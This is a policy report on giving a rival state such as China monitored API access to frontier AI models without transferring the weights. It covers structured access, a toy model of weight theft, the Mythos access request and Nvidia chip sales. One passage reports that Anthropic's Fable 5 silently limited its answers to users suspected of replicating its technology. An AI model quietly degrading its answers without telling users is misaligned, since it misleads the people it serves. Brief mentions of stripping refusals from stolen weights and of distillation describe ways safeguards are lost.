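# Giving Rival States Monitored Access to Frontier AI Instead of the Model Itself

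## Giving access to a model without handing it over

One proposal in AI policy is that a country ahead in artificial intelligence should let a rival government use its best models without giving it a copy. The United States and China are the obvious pair. American companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run some of the most capable systems in the world. People who favour the idea expect that access to such a system would give China something it wants, such as progress in medicine or science or higher economic output, and so less reason to steal an American model or race to build an equal one. They also see an advantage in keeping the model on computers the American side controls, with its safeguards in force.

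In this report, the leader is the state ahead in AI, the provider is the company or body that runs the service, and the recipient is the government that gets access.

### What a holder of the weights can do

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. It is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which a computer processes enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts each weight until the model predicts the text well. To run the model, a computer turns a user's request into numbers and combines them with the weights in a long chain of multiplications and additions. This produces a probability for every fragment of text that might come next. The computer picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

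The list of weights is long but portable. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.AI designed its next flagship with roughly 3 trillion parameters, which for this purpose are the weights. At one byte each, they take up about three terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Someone could therefore carry away a model that takes a data centre to serve to many users.

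An API, or application programming interface, lets people use a model while the file stays with the provider. The user's software sends a request over the internet, and the provider's computers run the model and send back the answer. The provider knows which account sent each request and can record it, filter both the request and the answer, count how many requests an account makes, and refuse to answer. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, distinguishes between the model as a file, which people can inspect, copy and share, and the model as a tool, which people can use without seeing the file.

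A state that holds a model's weights can do things that an API user cannot. It can run the model without the filters, logs and account checks that the developer's service puts around it. It can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, or to gain abilities that the developer deliberately left out. It can run the model in a closed building, where no outsider sees the requests. It can also give copies to others, and it can keep the model forever, whatever happens to its relations with the country that supplied it.

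An API user can still try to get around a model's safeguards, and can save its answers and train another model on them, a technique called distillation that American companies now work hard to block. Someone who holds a copy of the model still needs the chips and electricity to run it, and gets no later versions. Because the field moves so fast, the copy may be worth much less after a year or two, although a dangerous ability remains dangerous even if a better model exists.

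Shevlane argued that a provider cannot hand over enough of a model for good uses but too little for bad ones. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive replies. Users could get no text from it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the chatbot. Holding back part of a file is a poor way to block only some uses, since the file works equally well for all of them.

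### A ladder of arrangements

There are several ways to share a model that fall between a web service and a free download. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, split every such decision into three choices: which group gets access, to which part of the model, and how (for example, by asking it questions, inspecting it or retraining it). Many combinations are possible, but five arrangements cover the range that matters between states.

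| Arrangement | Where the weights are | Who can see use | Who can limit use | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial API | Provider's data centres | Provider | Provider; leader's government by law | Provider or leader's government |
| Restricted tier for approved users | Provider's data centres | Provider, which has vetted each user | Provider, user by user; leader's government by law | Provider or leader's government |
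| Hosted deployment abroad | Data centre on the recipient's soil, under the provider's control | Provider, as far as the agreement allows | Provider; both governments by law | Provider or either government |
| Transferred weights | Recipient's computers | Recipient | Recipient | Recipient |
| Public release | Anyone's computers | Each user, for its own use only | Each user, for its own copy | Nobody |

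OpenAI's early GPT-3 service shows how finely a provider can limit use of an ordinary API. According to Shevlane, the company treated some uses as generally safe, such as pulling keywords out of a passage. It banned others, such as spam, and judged some, such as writing social media posts, case by case. OpenAI could monitor users, block those who broke the rules, and change the rules later. The weakness is that the provider may not know who is using the model, because an account may belong to a reseller or a subsidiary in another country.

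The leader's government also has power over the service, even though it doesn't run it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop offering two models, Mythos and Fable 5, to anyone who wasn't a US national, according to Gordon (2026) in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*. Anthropic responded by temporarily suspending both models for all users.

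Anthropic judged Mythos's hacking abilities too dangerous for open sale. It instead began by giving a chosen group of companies and agencies access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair weaknesses in their own systems, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Gordon reported that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, eventually took part. Vetting widened access in this case, because the alternative was to offer the model to nobody outside the company. If Beijing ever got a formal arrangement, it would probably look more like Glasswing than like an ordinary account, with a named customer and negotiated terms.

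Hosted deployment puts the machines inside the recipient's borders while the provider keeps control of the weights. It appeals to governments that want their data to stay under their own law, and has been tried mainly in the Gulf states. But the recipient controls the land, the power supply and the police, so the provider has to rely on encryption, tamper-resistant hardware and its own staff to protect the weights from a state that could enter the building. Shevlane discussed a related method, in which encrypted weights work only with a secret key that trusted hardware can store, but still judged control over software on a user's own machines "an uphill struggle". A rival would have a strong reason to try to break in, whereas a friendly host may have little.

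Once a provider transfers a model's weights, it has almost no way to check whether the recipient is keeping a contractual promise not to copy or alter the model. Licence keys that expire would restore a little control, but Shevlane considered them likely to be less secure than the equivalent on a cloud service. They also don't let the provider see what the user does.

Public release produces an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. Kembery and colleagues pointed to two irreversible effects. Copies spread worldwide, and governments lose track of who uses the model and for what. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot release models this way, and a government that cannot get an American API, or does not want one, can use theirs.

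The large gap in the ladder lies between hosted deployment and transferred weights. Up to and including hosted deployment, the provider or the leader can revoke access. A provider that starts with an API can hand over the weights later, but it cannot undo that transfer. This asymmetry favours caution, but Kembery and colleagues warned that overly tight access leaves valuable uses undeveloped and concentrates decisions about AI in few hands. A recipient government is likely to feel that concentration most.

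### Where structured access came from

Structured access means letting people use a model through a controlled service, under conditions the provider sets and can enforce. The term comes from Shevlane's 2022 chapter, which was about how developers share their models, not about relations between states. AI researchers were then debating "publication norms", meaning whether a laboratory should publish a new model and what to leave out if it did. OpenAI had released its GPT-2 model in stages, starting with small versions because it believed they would write less convincing fake news. They did, but they were also worse at nearly everything else. The debate had mostly been about which files to release, and Shevlane wanted developers to ask instead how people should be able to interact with a model.

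Shevlane wanted AI to be released safely to the public, to companies building products and to researchers. He compared a provider to the laboratories that make DNA to order and must screen each order for anything that could go into a weapon. He called for controls on how people use a system, and for further controls to stop them from altering or rebuilding it to escape the first set. Researchers would get special arrangements. For instance, they could send the developer a tool that examines the inside of the model and get back only the results. Shevlane hardly mentioned foreign governments. Where he discussed governments as users, he suggested that structured access could help *deny* AI to those that would use it for political repression.

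Offering structured access to a rival state would therefore use it for a purpose nobody designed it for, and one immediate difficulty is who would govern the provider. Shevlane expected critics to object that structured access centralises power in the hands of developers. He proposed placing the provider inside a wider system of governance, in which a regulator or an independent body would set the standards for who may use what. That can work for citizens who have some say over the regulator, but an American provider's regulator would be the American government, which is China's rival. Unless the two countries set up a joint body, China could use the model but would have no say in the terms.

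### Rivals, allies and customers

A rival here is a state that the leader's government treats as a strategic adversary and that has frontier developers of its own, or a realistic prospect of them. China meets both conditions and even has models worth withholding. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Chinese authorities discussed limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced systems at meetings that included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. An adversary with no such developers would be a simpler case, because it would have no competing programme that it might slow down if given access.

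Britain is an ally that shares intelligence with the United States and has a defence treaty with it through NATO, so an American provider has little reason to fear that British officials will use a model against American interests. The United Arab Emirates is a non-aligned customer. It buys American technology without a mutual-defence treaty and also trades heavily with China. The worry in Washington is less about what the Emirates might do with a model than about who else might get it. OpenAI's list of places where it supports its API and the matching list in Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* both include Britain and the Emirates but not China.

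Evidence from allies and customers is a poor guide to how a rival would respond. Allies and customers worry about losing a service they have come to need, and a rival would too, but the leader has far more reasons to cut off a rival than an ally. Only a rival has to assume that the provider's records of its requests could help a military opponent.

### The position in 2026

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China, including Hong Kong. Under OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, the company can block or suspend an account for using its services from an unsupported country or offering them there. OpenAI closed its API to developers in China in 2024. Beijing had already long blocked ChatGPT itself, and GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* described the API as the back door that Chinese developers had used until then.

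Anthropic, OpenAI and Google differ on whether to serve Chinese firms that operate abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation more than half owned by companies from China or another unsupported region, wherever it operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use its models for military purposes or for distillation. OpenAI and Google sell to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Financial Times investigation reported in Constantin's *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2026), even though all three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged ties to the Chinese military. The sales are legal because American export controls apply to particular entities and places.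 OpenAI defended its sales by saying that it serves such firms only where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse, and that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access" (The News International, *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*, 2026).

That is close to the reasoning behind structured access, but it covers companies buying a commercial product in a third country and is not an offer to the Chinese state. The bans also don't hold completely. Chinese companies seem to have kept using Anthropic's products despite its rules, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*, a report from the end of August 2026. The report adds that officials in Beijing fear others could use Mythos as a weapon against China, and that they question why Anthropic denies the country access to such systems for normal purposes.

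## The argument for offering a rival access

Writers on AI policy have proposed sharing AI with other countries since at least 2023. Most had poorer countries or allies in mind, and those who included a rival tended to attach conditions it would find hard to accept. Anyone arguing for giving China monitored use of an American model has to borrow much of the reasoning from these proposals.

### Who has proposed sharing, and with whom

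*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four international bodies that governments might set up to deal with AI. One, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would be a partnership of governments and companies that buys or develops advanced AI and gives its members access. Its more ordinary purpose would be to serve countries that commercial developers neglect. The paper also suggests, "more speculatively", that access could be a reward for joining a system of rules, such as stricter regulation of AI or limits on military AI. It adds that the Collaborative could ease a race between states, because falling behind would do a state less harm. A rival could in principle join on the same terms as anyone else.

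Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sorted the reasons for sharing into three groups: helping poorer countries grow, helping them shape their own technology, and serving the foreign policy of the states that lead in AI. The last group includes tying access to compliance with safety rules, much as Ho and colleagues had suggested, and strengthening partnerships to limit the influence of strategic competitors. In the latter case, the leader shares its AI with third countries to counter the rival. Dennis and colleagues noted that Trump administration officials favoured spreading American AI abroad for this reason.

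Other recent proposals also leave out rival states. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) focuses on "Global Majority" countries, roughly those outside the rich West, and pairs wider access with measures to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. Governments have mostly discussed access for friendly countries. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that the G7, a group of rich democracies, debated "trusted partner" access to American models in June 2026. China's top diplomat was meanwhile calling for a global organisation for AI cooperation.

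In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed offering rivals the benefits of AI, but only after they had more or less lost. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, keep chips from its adversaries and use AI to build military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to a growing circle of countries that supported it. Eventually even its worst adversaries, by then isolated, would do better to take the same deal as everyone else and "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, quoted this passage in *The Hopium Wars* to attack it.

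Amodei returned to the plan in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The coalition would start with democracies and then admit "less naturally aligned" countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression, which the Chinese government would probably read as a demand to change how it rules. The benefits include faster spread of AI's economic gains and joint approval of new drugs, neither of which would require a country to use a frontier model itself.

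Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objected that Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons but forgets how states dealt with them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency covered rivals as well as friends, because the harm from a nuclear accident or a stolen bomb would not have been confined to one alliance. Ryan wants rivals inside a common system of rules and verification, which is different from letting them use the models. But a state might be more willing to accept the rules if it also got some access to the models.

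A leader could offer a rival less than it offers an ally. An ally might get the newest general model, while a rival might get a specialised model that repairs software, a general model one or two generations old, or a service too slow for large projects. In return, the leader could ask the rival to halt its riskiest AI development and not to steal the leader's model weights. The less the leader offers, the less it can expect in return. A government is unlikely to give up a national AI programme for access that the leader can end at any time, because such access brings benefits but little lasting power.

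### Five premises

The argument for offering access to a rival needs five claims to be at least roughly true:

1. Much of what the rival wants from a frontier model comes from using it.
2. A provider can supply that use without giving up control of the model.
3. A rival that has use gains less from stealing the model or racing to build its own.
4. The leader gains too.
5. The rival would accept.

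American models are already popular with researchers and company experts in China, who use proxies abroad to get around the American developers' bans. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, wrote that the Chinese authorities had implicitly tolerated this. These users want roughly what an API sells, but a government may also want the secrecy and permanence that only the weights provide.

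An ordinary API lets customers use a model while the provider keeps the weights, but that may not be enough to protect the model. Ho and colleagues warned that developers may struggle to prevent imitation of a widely used model and to stop attackers from copying its weights from the systems that run it. A rival state with a large account would have more opportunities to imitate the model and perhaps to steal its weights.

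The claim about theft and racing matters most because it gives the leader a reason to help an adversary. A state that can already get medical research and better software from a service gains less from having its own copy of the model. But the rival's developers could also use the service for AI research and improve their own models, which would speed up the race that the leader hoped to slow.

By selling a rival access, the leader would gain income, some knowledge of what the rival does with the model, and the ability to cut off access if relations worsened. Fewer copies might also run without safeguards. But the leader could give up part of its lead. Amodei imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses, of whom 10 million could work on military strategy and another 10 million on weapons research. If he is even half right, a rival would gain power from using the model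 even without having a copy of it.

There is some sign that China would accept an offer. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that a Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos in 2026 and Amodei refused. But MacCarthy also reported that Chinese authorities had recently told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, saying that security flaws let the United States watch what users did. Some Chinese observers have a wider suspicion, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, that Washington seeks negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small and turns to pressure when its lead is large. To them, an offer of access would look like a way to keep China waiting while the United States pulls ahead.

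The argument has some force even if these claims are only partly true. A rival might be content with access for most purposes but want the weights for a few, and whether it would still try to steal them depends on how much it values each.

### When access would deter theft

A small numerical model, devised for this report, makes the claim about theft more exact. Its numbers are arbitrary, and only their relative sizes matter.

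- W is the value to the rival of holding the weights.
- p is the chance that an attempt to steal them succeeds.
- c is the cost of the attempt.
- A is the value to the rival of continued access.
- q is the chance that the leader catches a failed attempt and ends access.

Without access, the rival risks only the cost of trying. Theft pays if

pW > c.

With access, a rival that leaves the weights alone keeps A. If it tries to steal them, it pays c and one of three things happens. It succeeds, with probability p, and gets W. The model assumes that a successful thief no longer needs access, so A is then worth nothing to it. It fails and the leader catches it, with probability (1 − p)q, and it loses A. Or it fails without the leader noticing, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), and keeps A. The attempt is therefore worth pW − c + (1 − p)(1 − q)A, which the rival compares with the A it would have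 had anyway. Rearranging gives the condition under which theft pays:

pW − c > A[p + (1 − p)q].

The left side is what the rival expects to gain from an attempt. The right side is the value of the access it expects to lose, either because a stolen copy replaces that access or because the leader cuts it off.

Suppose W = 100, p = 0.3 and c = 10. An attempt is worth 30 − 10 = 20, so a rival without access should try. Now suppose access is worth A = 40 and the leader catches half of all failed attempts, so q = 0.5. The right side is 40 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 26. Since 20 is less than 26, access deters the theft. The table shows how easily that result changes.

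| Case | Expected gain from theft | Access the rival expects to give up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | 20 | 0 | Theft pays |
| Access worth 40 | 20 | 26 | Access deters theft |
| Rival expects only half of A to last | 20 | 13 | Theft pays |
| Access raises p to 0.4 | 30 | 28 | Theft pays |
| Successful thief still values access in full | 20 | 14 | Theft pays |

The rival's choice depends heavily on how long it expects access to last. With these numbers, theft is the better option unless the rival expects to receive at least 77 per cent of A. A withdrawal such as that of Mythos and Fable 5 in June 2026 would lower that expectation, even if the leader later restored the service.

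Access can also make theft easier. It brings the rival's staff into contact with the provider's, opens network connections and, under hosted deployment, puts the weights within the rival's reach. In the example, access stops deterring theft once it raises the chance of success from 30 per cent to more than 37.5 per cent. A hosted deployment inside China would surely exceed that threshold unless its hardware protections were very good, but an API account might barely raise the chance.

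The assumption that a successful thief no longer needs access favours the argument for sharing, because it means that a rival that gains 100 from theft also gives up 40. But a stolen copy ages, so a rival that stole one unnoticed might still want access. At the extreme, it would value access as much as before and lose that value only if the leader caught a failed attempt. Its expected loss would then fall to 40 × 0.35 = 14, which is less than the expected gain of 20, so it would gain on balance by attempting theft. The true expected loss is probably between 14 and 26, a range that includes the expected gain.

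A should count only the value that access adds to what the rival already has. A country with good models of its own, free use of open-weight models and a supply of proxy accounts loses less when a formal arrangement ends. Those alternatives also make stolen weights less valuable, so they don't by themselves determine whether theft is worthwhile. But if AI becomes more valuable and W and A both grow by the same factor, theft becomes worthwhile again once that factor exceeds 2.5, provided the cost of an attempt stays at 10, because that cost is then small relative to the gain from theft. Access that was enough to deter theft of one generation of models may be too little for the next.

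The leader has other ways to deter theft. If better security cut the chance of success below 10 per cent, an attempt would not be worthwhile for the rival, and the leader would not need to offer anything. The leader could also punish theft. In July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened unspecified sanctions over the theft of AI companies' intellectual property, after the Beijing company Moonshot released a model said to rival some of the best American ones. InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, adds that China's Commerce Ministry promised "all necessary measures" in reply.

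In the model, if the leader offered no access, deterring theft would require a penalty of more than 57 on the rival each time the leader caught a failed attempt. If the leader also offered access, and the rival expected only half of it to last, a penalty of just over 20 would be enough. The case for access is therefore stronger when it adds to security and sanctions than when it replaces them. Access is also worth most to a leader that is already good at catching thieves. If the leader caught fewer than about 29 per cent of failed attempts, even access worth the full 40 would not deter theft.

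Racing is harder to discourage than theft. A rival that builds its own models breaks no law and has no reason to hide it, so the leader can make access depend on restraint only if both sides agree on what restraint means and can check for it. Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be highly difficult. The rival also has a reason to keep building while it uses the leader's service, because its own programme protects it against losing access. If it expects a reward for slowing down, it has a reason to speed up first so that it has more to trade.

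Tegmark objected to Amodei's plan because he thinks that if the West tries to win decisively, China will respond in kind, and both will neglect safety in the hurry. He called this a suicide race because he thinks AI as capable as humans will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it, so both countries would lose no matter which built it first. Offering a rival benefits while seeking military superiority might therefore make it race harder. Tegmark wants each country to adopt safety standards out of self-interest and use only AI that it can control. Countries could still offer monitored access under that arrangement, but it would no longer be a reward for giving up the race.

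### The case for keeping access out of the talks

In May 2026 President Trump and President Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution in July, thought that China's access to American models should not be on the agenda. They conceded that Chinese institutions might find the latest models useful for defending their networks, but they agreed with the industry analyst Paul Triolo that allowing such access had become "politically radioactive" in the United States.

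That is a judgement about American politics in 2026, and it does not show that access would fail. MacCarthy and Schonander also had a more general reason for avoiding an exchange of favours. They wanted technical experts from the two governments to tell each other how they test models for dangerous abilities and reduce the risks. Each side would then take the steps it thought sensible, whatever the other did. Their example is the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither president's commitment depended on the other's, so neither had to trust the other to keep it. Trading access for restraint would require considerable trust, because the leading state could stop the service and the rival could go on building in secret.

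They also recalled that the discussion at the first official US–China meeting on AI, in Geneva in 2024, drifted into politics and trade. The Americans had sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, gave a similar account and added that the Chinese officials had hoped to get export controls lifted. Offering model access at the next meeting might cause the same problem, because each government would send people to bargain over it.

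Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, rejected any deal of "chips for safety", in which the United States would relax its controls on AI chips and China would promise stronger safety measures. He also thought a grand bargain to end the AI competition was "neither realistic nor desirable". His objection applies only partly to model access, because a provider can close an account, whereas the United States cannot recall a chip it has shipped, and the buyer can use that chip to train its own models. Even so, Singer's account of China's recent behaviour weakens the case for offering access in exchange for safety measures, because Chinese institutions have begun to invest more in safety on their own. Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks, and according to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, its results were similar to Anthropic's. Where China already has its own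 reasons to test its models, the United States would be giving access in return for testing that would probably happen anyway.

This reasoning works better for safety testing than for theft. Beijing has an interest in preventing a Chinese model from helping terrorists make a weapon, but it has no comparable incentive not to steal American weights, and exchanging testing methods would not give it one. Someone who supports access mainly to deter theft could therefore accept everything Singer says about safety and still want to offer Beijing a reason not to steal.

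Sharing tests and safety research would at least avoid handing over anything like a frontier model. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (July 2026) argued that both countries would benefit, and that the next advance in testing could as easily come from China as from the United States. That would make the exchange more equal than model access, where one side supplies and the other receives. Even so, Singer would not have either country explain how it gets models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialised biological knowledge that could increase the danger.

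MacCarthy is less hostile to access than the Brookings article might suggest. In his article on Chinese use of American models through proxies, published the same day, he argued that bans on each other's best models would hurt both countries. American companies depend on Chinese models too. Airbnb reportedly uses one from Alibaba for customer service, and Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. He proposed that a neutral body set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and that approved auditors test both countries' models against them. Models that passed could be sold across the border. Chinese users might then get American models as ordinary customers, without Washington having to offer access as a concession or Beijing having to give up anything in return.

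The two governments have since taken only modest steps. In September 2026 they agreed to continue talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi then agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Just before that meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China.

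## What a rival government wants from a frontier model

The argument for access starts from the claim that a rival can get much of what it wants from a frontier model by using it. Whether that is true depends on the rival's aim. China's government has at least five aims, and civilian work is the only one that a monitored service could support and Washington would probably permit.

| What China might want | Could monitored access supply it? | Would the United States allow it? |
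|---|---|---|
| Higher productivity in civilian work | Almost entirely | Probably, with checks on users |
| Finding and repairing flaws in its own software | Yes, if China shows the provider its code | Not with the strongest models |
| Military and intelligence work | In part, but the provider could see it | No |
| Faster AI research of its own | Largely | No |
| Freedom from dependence on a supplier | No | Does not arise |

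A hospital that wants help with its records, or a factory that wants better scheduling software, does not need the model's weights. The US government has also been more willing to lift export controls on general models than on specialised ones. By July 2026 it had done so for Fable, Anthropic's model for the general public, after new safeguards were in place, while Mythos remained available only to some "trusted" American organisations, according to The Straits Times.

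Chinese law would limit even civilian access. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. Providers must keep their models' output within the state's content rules, and a service that could sway public opinion needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. The authorities can block a foreign service that doesn't comply. But the measures exempt companies and research institutes that use a model internally, so Beijing could accept an American model for laboratories and factories without opening it to the public.

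Access for repairing software is harder to arrange. A model such as Mythos finds flaws by examining code, so a Chinese bank would have to show its code to an American company, which might learn of the flaws before the bank had fixed them. The United States worries that a Chinese user who finds a flaw could as easily attack American systems as repair its own, since both countries run much of the same software. In one assessment Mythos wrote working attack code at the first attempt more than 83 per cent of the time, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. In June 2026 Washington allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to just over 100 companies and institutions, all of them American, as The Business Times reported in *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). China might get some of the benefit without any access, because anyone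 can install the repairs that American users make to widely shared open-source code.

No army would willingly send its war plans to a computer that its main adversary controls. Intelligence agencies could use an American service for dull tasks such as translating public documents, but for anything sensitive they would want the weights in their own building. The US government would refuse both military and intelligence uses if it knew of them.

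The two sides' interests conflict most directly over AI research. A frontier model can write code and help run experiments for a Chinese developer as well as for an American one, without needing secret data. American companies already restrict this use for ordinary customers. *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, Ferren's commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Anthropic apologised in June 2026 after it emerged that Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to users suspected of trying to replicate its technology. A formal agreement with China would presumably forbid such use outright, but a request for help with a training program can look much like any other programming request.

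Independence is the only thing a rival government wants that monitored access works against. Zhang recounts in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that the most advanced AI should be supplied to everyone openly and cheaply, and did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that. Liu is an engineer with no role in setting policy, but the worry about depending on American companies extends even to American allies. Ferren mentions reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told other G7 leaders that the June export ban showed the danger of relying on American models.

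China would probably use an American model mostly for civilian work. Of the reasons a government might want a frontier model, this is the least likely to lead it to steal one or race to match it. Monitored access could still slow the race a little by taking paying customers away from Chinese developers, but that gives Beijing a reason to refuse it.

### The request in Singapore

The closest thing to a real test came in April 2026, when a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos at a closed-door meeting in Singapore. The Carnegie Endowment hosted the meeting as a "Track 2" dialogue, an unofficial discussion of the kind that often prepares for formal talks. Anthropic refused on the spot, according to The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*. The New York Times revealed the exchange in May, and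 Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* relays the main points.

The Chinese government did not formally make this request. American officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved it, but that is their guess. Because Anthropic refused at once, the two sides never discussed what the company could record or which Chinese bodies could use the model, and a real offer would probably depend on those terms. The request does suggest that some people close to Chinese policy thought access to Mythos was worth having even without the weights. It also showed how Washington would react, since officials at the White House National Security Council were alarmed that anyone had asked.

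The Next Web, citing a Bloomberg report, says Chinese officials feared Mythos as a weapon and resented being denied it. By August they were drafting responses in case Washington acted first. The options included sanctions and placing American AI companies on a list of restricted entities. Such penalties would be mostly symbolic for Anthropic, which does no business in China. Access would ease the resentment more than the fear, because China could use Mythos to repair some of its own systems, but the United States could still use it to attack the rest.

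Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, concluded that China had to build its own equivalent of Mythos. According to OODA Loop's *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*, Zhou called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and thought the Americans were "astute" to set up Project Glasswing, which gave defenders early access to it. Zhou's company sells security to the Chinese government, so it would profit from a Chinese programme to build such a model.

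DeepSeek relied on its chief executive's personal wealth until Mythos appeared, then raised $7.4 billion from outside investors. Three people familiar with the chief executive's thinking told Yang, Liu and Osawa, reporters at The Information, that Mythos had prompted the change. This fits the view that withholding a model makes a rival build faster. But sharing Mythos might not have prevented the fundraising, since trying the model could have made DeepSeek even keener to match it.

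### What China did with the chips it was offered

Nvidia's chips are better evidence of how Beijing treats American technology, because Washington approved their sale and Chinese companies wanted to buy them.

Nvidia weakened its H20 chip to fit American export rules. The Trump administration stopped its sale to China in April 2025 and agreed in July to license it again. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said on television that the idea was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer claims that the chip had a back door that would let someone track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied this. In August, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

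In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July 2026 that they could buy a limited number if they said how many they wanted and why. The total might stay below 200,000, which Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, put at less than half of what the companies had requested. Beijing was trying to meet demand for computing power while protecting its own chip makers, and it also had cybersecurity concerns. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, thought the purchases were meant to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China kept working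 towards self-sufficiency.

By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received only about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland, James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). In early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes this to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology.

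Two weeks later Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China, AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The companies themselves seem to have wanted more. By late October, one mainland quote for a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026), though buyers may not have paid that price.

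An API would give Beijing more to object to than a chip does. Chinese officials suspected that someone could track Nvidia's H20 chip or shut it down remotely, and Nvidia could deny it. An API provider openly does both, since it records requests and can close the account. A chip also stays with its buyer if relations break down. But an API needs no factory space or import licence, and Beijing could try one for a year and then stop using it.

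The H200 episode suggests that Beijing will take limited amounts of American technology where its own falls short, while it works on a replacement. The Singapore request fits this pattern, since China had nothing like Mythos. Any bargain is difficult because China would most want the models it cannot yet match, while the United States is most comfortable selling what China can nearly make itself. For example, the H200, the best chip China can buy under licence, is in Nvidia's second tier.

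### How good the alternatives are

China's other options limit what access is worth to it. Ferren cited estimates from mid-2026 that put China's leading models three to eight months behind the best American ones. A forecast by Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.AI, gives a second estimate of the gap, but only for one specific ability. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Tang said in June that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year. That would be about eight months after Anthropic released its Mythos preview. Tang has a commercial interest in the forecast, but after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, ChinaTalk also judged that China was getting close.

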